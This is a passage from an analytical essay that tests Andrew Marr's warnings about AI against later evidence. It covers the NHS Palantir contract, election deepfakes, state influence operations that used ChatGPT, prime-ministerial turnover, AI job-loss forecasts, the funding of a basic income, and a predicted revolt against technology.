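- full publication of the contract
- a firm guarantee that the public owns the data, including products derived from them
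- explicit encouragement for British companies to use the data to improve efficiency
- a revived Government Digital Service, the central team set up under David Cameron to bring digital skills into government.

The government has not fully met the first. NHS England originally blacked out 416 of the contract's 586 pages, and a legal challenge by the Good Law Project recovered only some of the text. NHS England now says on one web page that it has published the full contract, and on another that it has published "a version of" it. ICO's *Department of Health & Social Care (DHSC)* (2026), a March ruling by the information regulator, allowed the health department to withhold further information about the contract because that information concerned policymaking.

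The NHS is better protected on ownership, mostly because the terms that Mosley cited to Marr already covered it. Shadbolt still advised MPs to get a warranty from Palantir that the NHS data model contains none of the company's intellectual property. Without one, the NHS could discover while moving away from Palantir that it didn't own everything it needed.

Frith wants the next tender to leave more room for British technology, though foreign companies can bid and he did not say whether Palantir could. He also wants open standards, which may help a company like Infix more than any preference for British suppliers would. Hennessy told MPs that a British alternative would be easy to put together if the parts could come from several companies.

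In January 2025, two months before Marr's article, ministers announced an enlarged Government Digital Service inside the science department that Burnham later broke up. Dunn quotes officials who thought the old service had been "drifting". The skills that Marr wanted to build up are getting scarcer in the NHS.

Campaigners disagree about how much they won in November. Good Law Project called the decision a victory, while Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, said only that the new process "could" end the contract. The dates support Hegarty's caution. The tender will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, so the NHS is unlikely to have a new supplier before January 2029. Palantir's extension runs out that March. Thompson told MPs that changing suppliers can take one to three years, so the NHS will probably still need Palantir's help after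 the contract is due to end.

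## False information, job losses and public revolt

Marr also fears that fakes will mislead voters and that AI will take workers' jobs, and he expects a mass movement against technology. He has said much more about jobs than about fakes.

### Faked politicians

Marr's warning about fake voices and pictures is only part of one sentence in the March 2023 monologue. He seems to have said little or nothing more on LBC about deepfakes of British politicians, even around the 2024 general election. The station has covered the subject without him, including a report by Flaminia Luck on a fake video in which the MP George Freeman announced his defection. In April 2026 a guest from the defence think tank RUSI told LBC News that seven government departments shared responsibility for dealing with online disinformation, according to RUSI's *AI and the UK response to the threat of online disinformation*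 (2026).

Convincing fakes of party leaders were circulating within months of the monologue. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that government analysts had confirmed an audio clip of Keir Starmer was fake. Full Fact's fact-check *Keir Starmer is not promoting an investment scheme* (2023) identified a cloned Starmer voice promising returns of up to £40,000 a month. This was a fraud on savers, with no obvious political aim. Mishcon de Reya's *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024) cites research that found more than 100 Facebook video adverts impersonating Rishi Sunak, which may have reached 400,000 people in a month.

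The election was calmer than many people had feared. The engineering body IET reported that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the campaign. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told MPs in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that such material had meaningfully changed any election result in 2024. His reasons were that AI fakes were rare compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed them often already agreed with the message.

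A finding of "no conclusive evidence" doesn't prove that fakes had no effect. Labour won by a landslide, so a few thousand deceived voters couldn't have changed the government, though they might have changed the result in a close seat. Stockwell thought local contests were at greater risk because fewer fact-checkers watch them and voters may be more open-minded about the candidates.

He also found harms that don't show up in vote counts. People made deepfake pornography of female politicians, which could put other women off standing. Some voters could no longer tell whether real material was real. One candidate suffered online abuse because his profile picture looked edited and people decided he didn't exist. Stockwell partly blamed exaggerated talk about AI for that rumour, so warnings like Marr's can also do some damage. UK Election Analysis' *The AI election that wasn’t* makes a similar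 point with a Turing Institute survey, in which about 6 per cent of people recalled seeing a political deepfake but more than 90 per cent were worried about them.

Far more people now say they have seen a deepfake. *Are deepfakes a threat to democracy?* (Black, 2026), a blog post quoting the *Independent*, describes a poll of 2,005 adults that Opinium carried out for the think tank Demos just before the local and devolved elections of May 2026. Thirty per cent said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a politician or candidate in the run-up. The rise from 6 per cent is probably real, but the surveys may have asked different questions, and the Demos figure includes any AI-generated image, even an obvious joke. Respondents may also mistake real items for fakes, and they won't report fakes that fooled them.

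Some evidence about foreign propaganda comes from OpenAI, which can see how people use its models. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. The Russians ran a bogus research centre whose local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that those employees seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to forge leaked documents.

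Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, a level it had not recorded for any campaign it had previously disrupted. A different Russian campaign, which OpenAI described in August, seems to have reached relatively small audiences. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), false stories placed in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did. OpenAI can't see what the same operators do with other companies' models, and neither of the October campaigns was aimed mainly at Britain. Still, Marr was right that hostile states would use AI for disinformation. He stressed fake voices and pictures, but the more successful campaigns persuaded real news outlets to publish false stories.

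### Seven prime ministers since the iPhone

Marr's later complaint about technology and voters is about social media, not generative AI. In his New Statesman diary of 24 June 2026, he repeats a calculation by one of Starmer's former advisers that Britain had had seven prime ministers since 2007, the year of the first iPhone, and only three in the same number of years before that. Marr thinks this is partly due to the combination of "attack-dog social media with open and easily influenced parliaments".

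The adviser counted correctly. The earlier three prime ministers were Margaret Thatcher, John Major and Tony Blair, and the later seven left office for very different reasons.

| Prime minister | Took office | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Brown | June 2007 | Lost the 2010 election |
| David Cameron | May 2010 | Lost the Brexit referendum |
| Theresa May | July 2016 | Could not get her Brexit deal through Parliament |
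| Boris Johnson | July 2019 | Ministers resigned in large numbers after a series of scandals |
| Liz Truss | September 2022 | Financial markets rejected her unfunded tax cuts |
| Rishi Sunak | October 2022 | Lost the 2024 election |
| Keir Starmer | July 2024 | Resigned, and Burnham replaced him |

The turnover of prime ministers fits the timing of Brexit better than that of the iPhone. Only Brown and Cameron took office before the June 2016 referendum, and the other five followed within about eight years. Cameron governed for six years while most British adults were getting their first smartphone. The comparison also depends on an unusually settled earlier period. Britain had five prime ministers between April 1955 and October 1964, from Churchill to Wilson, long before smartphones existed.

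Other countries adopted smartphones without the same turnover of leaders. Angela Merkel led Germany from 2005 to 2021, and Mark Rutte was prime minister of the Netherlands from 2010 to 2024. Marr could answer that he blames social media only where parliaments are easily influenced. Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote, which makes a sudden revolt harder.

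Australia is the best evidence for Marr's argument. Its governing parties threw out four sitting prime ministers between 2010 and 2018, as social media was taking over politics. But both main parties changed their rules to make it harder to remove a leader, and Scott Morrison, who took over in 2018, lasted the whole of the next parliament even though Australians were still using social media. If social media makes MPs panic, whether that panic brings down a government seems to depend on party rules.

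Marr's source, an adviser whose boss had just fallen from power, may also have preferred to blame phones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, described Burnham taking office in July amid "strained public services, an unmanageable cost of living, and low trust in politicians". Any of these could have hurt Starmer even without the internet. Marr does say that social media is only "part of the story", and that modest claim may well be right.

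### The "giant wave" of job losses

Three months earlier, in a New Statesman column of 5 March, Marr had explained political upheaval quite differently. *Left populism is here to stay* (Marr, 2026) argues that big political change comes from big economic change, and that AI plays a large part in it. The column is his fullest and most serious statement on jobs.

Marr wrote the column after the Greens won a by-election in Gorton and Denton. He argued that young people already faced unaffordable housing and expensive student loans, and that "a giant wave of job destruction by AI" would now take away their careers between that year and the next general election. "I hope to God I've got this wrong, but I fear not," he wrote.

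Marr overstates some of his evidence. He says the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies to go within a few years. The IMF's 2024 estimate was that AI is likely to affect 60 per cent of those jobs, and that roughly half of the affected jobs might benefit. He is more careful with the forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI *could* wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in five years. Amodei sells the technology, but he also has reason to play down a forecast that might bring regulation.

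Marr himself asks whether the warnings are self-interested hype from companies that need to convince investors, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's view that these companies can recoup their spending only by destroying jobs elsewhere. He believes the warnings anyway, because former insiders and outside analysts agree with them and because graduates are getting far fewer job offers. His evidence for the drop in offers is "dramatic accounts" from colleges and universities. Employers also had other reasons to hire fewer beginners, including the rise in employers' national insurance in April 2025. It would help to know whether offers fell faster for work AI does well, such as routine coding, than for work it barely affects.

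By the end of 2026 senior Labour politicians were using similar language. In *A modern Britain*, a lecture he gave on 30 November, the Labour MP Darren Jones (2026) cites Windfall Trust estimates that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers. At worst the state would lose £50 billion a year in tax and spend £20 billion more on welfare. These are projections, and the range is wide enough to include both a difficult few years and a catastrophe. Jones also questions whether the young will suffer most. He says some firms are considering replacing staff with 10 to 15 years' experience with younger, cheaper people who are better at using AI.

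The best argument against Marr's timetable is that British firms haven't yet done much with AI. In July the business minister Blair McDougall told MPs that adoption was often "quite widespread but quite shallow", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). John Cooper, a Conservative member, recalled hearing at Newcastle University that a household-name company had asked the university to "give us AI" without knowing what it wanted. A firm at that stage is unlikely to be replacing half its junior staff. But McDougall was describing a delay, and firms could start cutting jobs quickly once they learn to use the tools properly.

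Job totals can also miss the harm AI does to pay. In *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities*, Ali retells the story of Petr Cermoch, a freelance subtitle translator. After ChatGPT arrived, clients asked him to correct a machine's translations for 70 per cent less than he used to earn. He still had work, so he would not have been counted as unemployed. Ali also mentions an American study that found drivers' pay fell in cities with many self-driving vehicles, compared with cities that had few. If AI mostly lowers pay, Marr could be wrong about the number of jobs and still be right that many young people will lose a "decent, well-paying" career.

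Marr was also on the panel for the New Statesman podcast episode *Is AI coming for our jobs?* with his colleagues Rachel Cunliffe and Will Dunn. The published summary includes the listeners' questions but not the answers, so it doesn't show what he thinks.

### Living on a basic income

In the June diary, Marr discusses Elon Musk's forecast that the economy will be ten times bigger in ten years and asks what that would feel like. Tenfold growth in a decade would require the economy to grow by about 26 per cent a year, doubling roughly every three years. The same growth would take 24 years at 10 per cent a year, the pace of China's best decades, and about 155 years at 1.5 per cent, which is closer to what Britain is used to.

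Marr doesn't say whether he believes the forecast. He reasonably asks what people would consume ten times more of, but households needn't consume ten times as much in a larger economy, because much of the extra output could be data centres and power stations. He accepts that such growth might abolish poverty as we know it.

His picture of middle-class life is much less cheerful. In it, the jobs have gone and the government pays everyone a universal basic income, a regular payment whether or not they work. People spend it on online entertainment, and the government taxes the "tech dopamine-suppliers" to fund the next payment. He says human beings become "a fleshy interruption in a huge financial and tech loop".

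The loop doesn't pay for itself as easily as Marr's "round and round" suggests. If the government hands out £100, people spend all of it with these firms, and the government taxes the firms at 40 per cent of revenue, it gets £40 back and has to find £60 elsewhere. That tax would be far heavier than the digital services tax Britain introduced in 2020, which took 2 per cent of revenue and would bring in £2 in this example.

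The firms do pass on some of the other £60 to staff, suppliers and shareholders, who spend it in turn. If all of it stayed in Britain and the government took 40 per cent of every later sale, it would collect £24 in the second round and £14.40 in the third, and would eventually recover the full £100. If half the money left after tax went abroad in each round, the government would recover only about £57. Jones fears this kind of loss and warns that Britain could create wealth with American technology and see other countries tax it.

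An economy ten times today's size would also give the government much more than entertainment to tax. A basic income that cost a third of today's national income would take little more than 3 per cent of that larger economy. Britain would still need the power to tax it. In March Marr had proposed a Europe-wide alliance that would make technology companies pay more tax in return for access to its markets. He wanted some of the proceeds of tax reform to go eventually towards "some kind of minimum basic income".

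The policy he mocks in June is close to one he recommended in March, and he doesn't explain the change. He may have had in mind a modest safety net in March and a whole population living on state payments in June, and a diary column may exaggerate. But his objection in June is mostly moral, so better funding wouldn't answer it. He imagines people at home in an incurious, fairly pleasant dream and writes, "But would it be living? It would not."

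The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974 with an imaginary machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had. Marr, though, gives no reason why people with a basic income would choose the machine. Plenty of pensioners live without paid work and spend their time on grandchildren, gardens and voluntary work. Marr's worry is strongest for people who have never had a job, or whose friends are all absorbed in their phones, because they might find it harder to live this way.

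### A revolt against technology

Marr then predicts that the next big political movement will be a "general technology rejection uprising". He describes its members as "the quiet army who unplug, refuse wi-fi, use coins and read maps". He sets no date and offers no evidence, and he jokes that the movement hasn't yet appeared on Musk's radar.

People who quietly give up wi-fi aren't yet a political movement. Marr would be proved right only if large numbers of them changed their habits for years and then organised or voted on the issue. Evidence could include a fall in phone use among people of working age, or candidates winning seats by promising to keep schools and public services usable without a smartphone. Fear of AI wouldn't be enough evidence, since frightened people may simply want stricter laws.

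There is little sign of such a movement in Britain by December 2026. Cash has been losing ground to cards and phones for well over a decade. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, told ministers in July that workers were "pretty frightened" of what AI would do, but workers can fear AI and still use it every day. A photograph in Ali's article shows a protester at a London demonstration against the harms of AI in February 2026 with a sign reading "It's not too late... to regulate". The protester was asking for government action, as is the Trades Union Congress when it calls for retraining and better social security. The roughly 60,000 extra people who withdrew their health records from wider NHS use came closer to unplugging, although many were objecting to Palantir in particular.

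Online anger is an unreliable measure too. OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, that posted comments blaming data centres for higher American electricity bills. The company called the underlying debate legitimate, but it needs data centres and so has an interest in drawing attention to foreign meddling among their opponents. Finding fake comments also doesn't show that most of the anger is fake.

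In his March column, Marr describes a more believable rebellion, by educated young people who can't find good work or afford a home. They wouldn't need to reject technology, and could organise it on their phones. The Greens had overtaken Labour in the polls when he wrote, so part of this revolt had arguably begun. But he doesn't show that fear of AI influenced voters in Gorton and Denton, and he says the Greens, like the other parties, weren't really confronting it.
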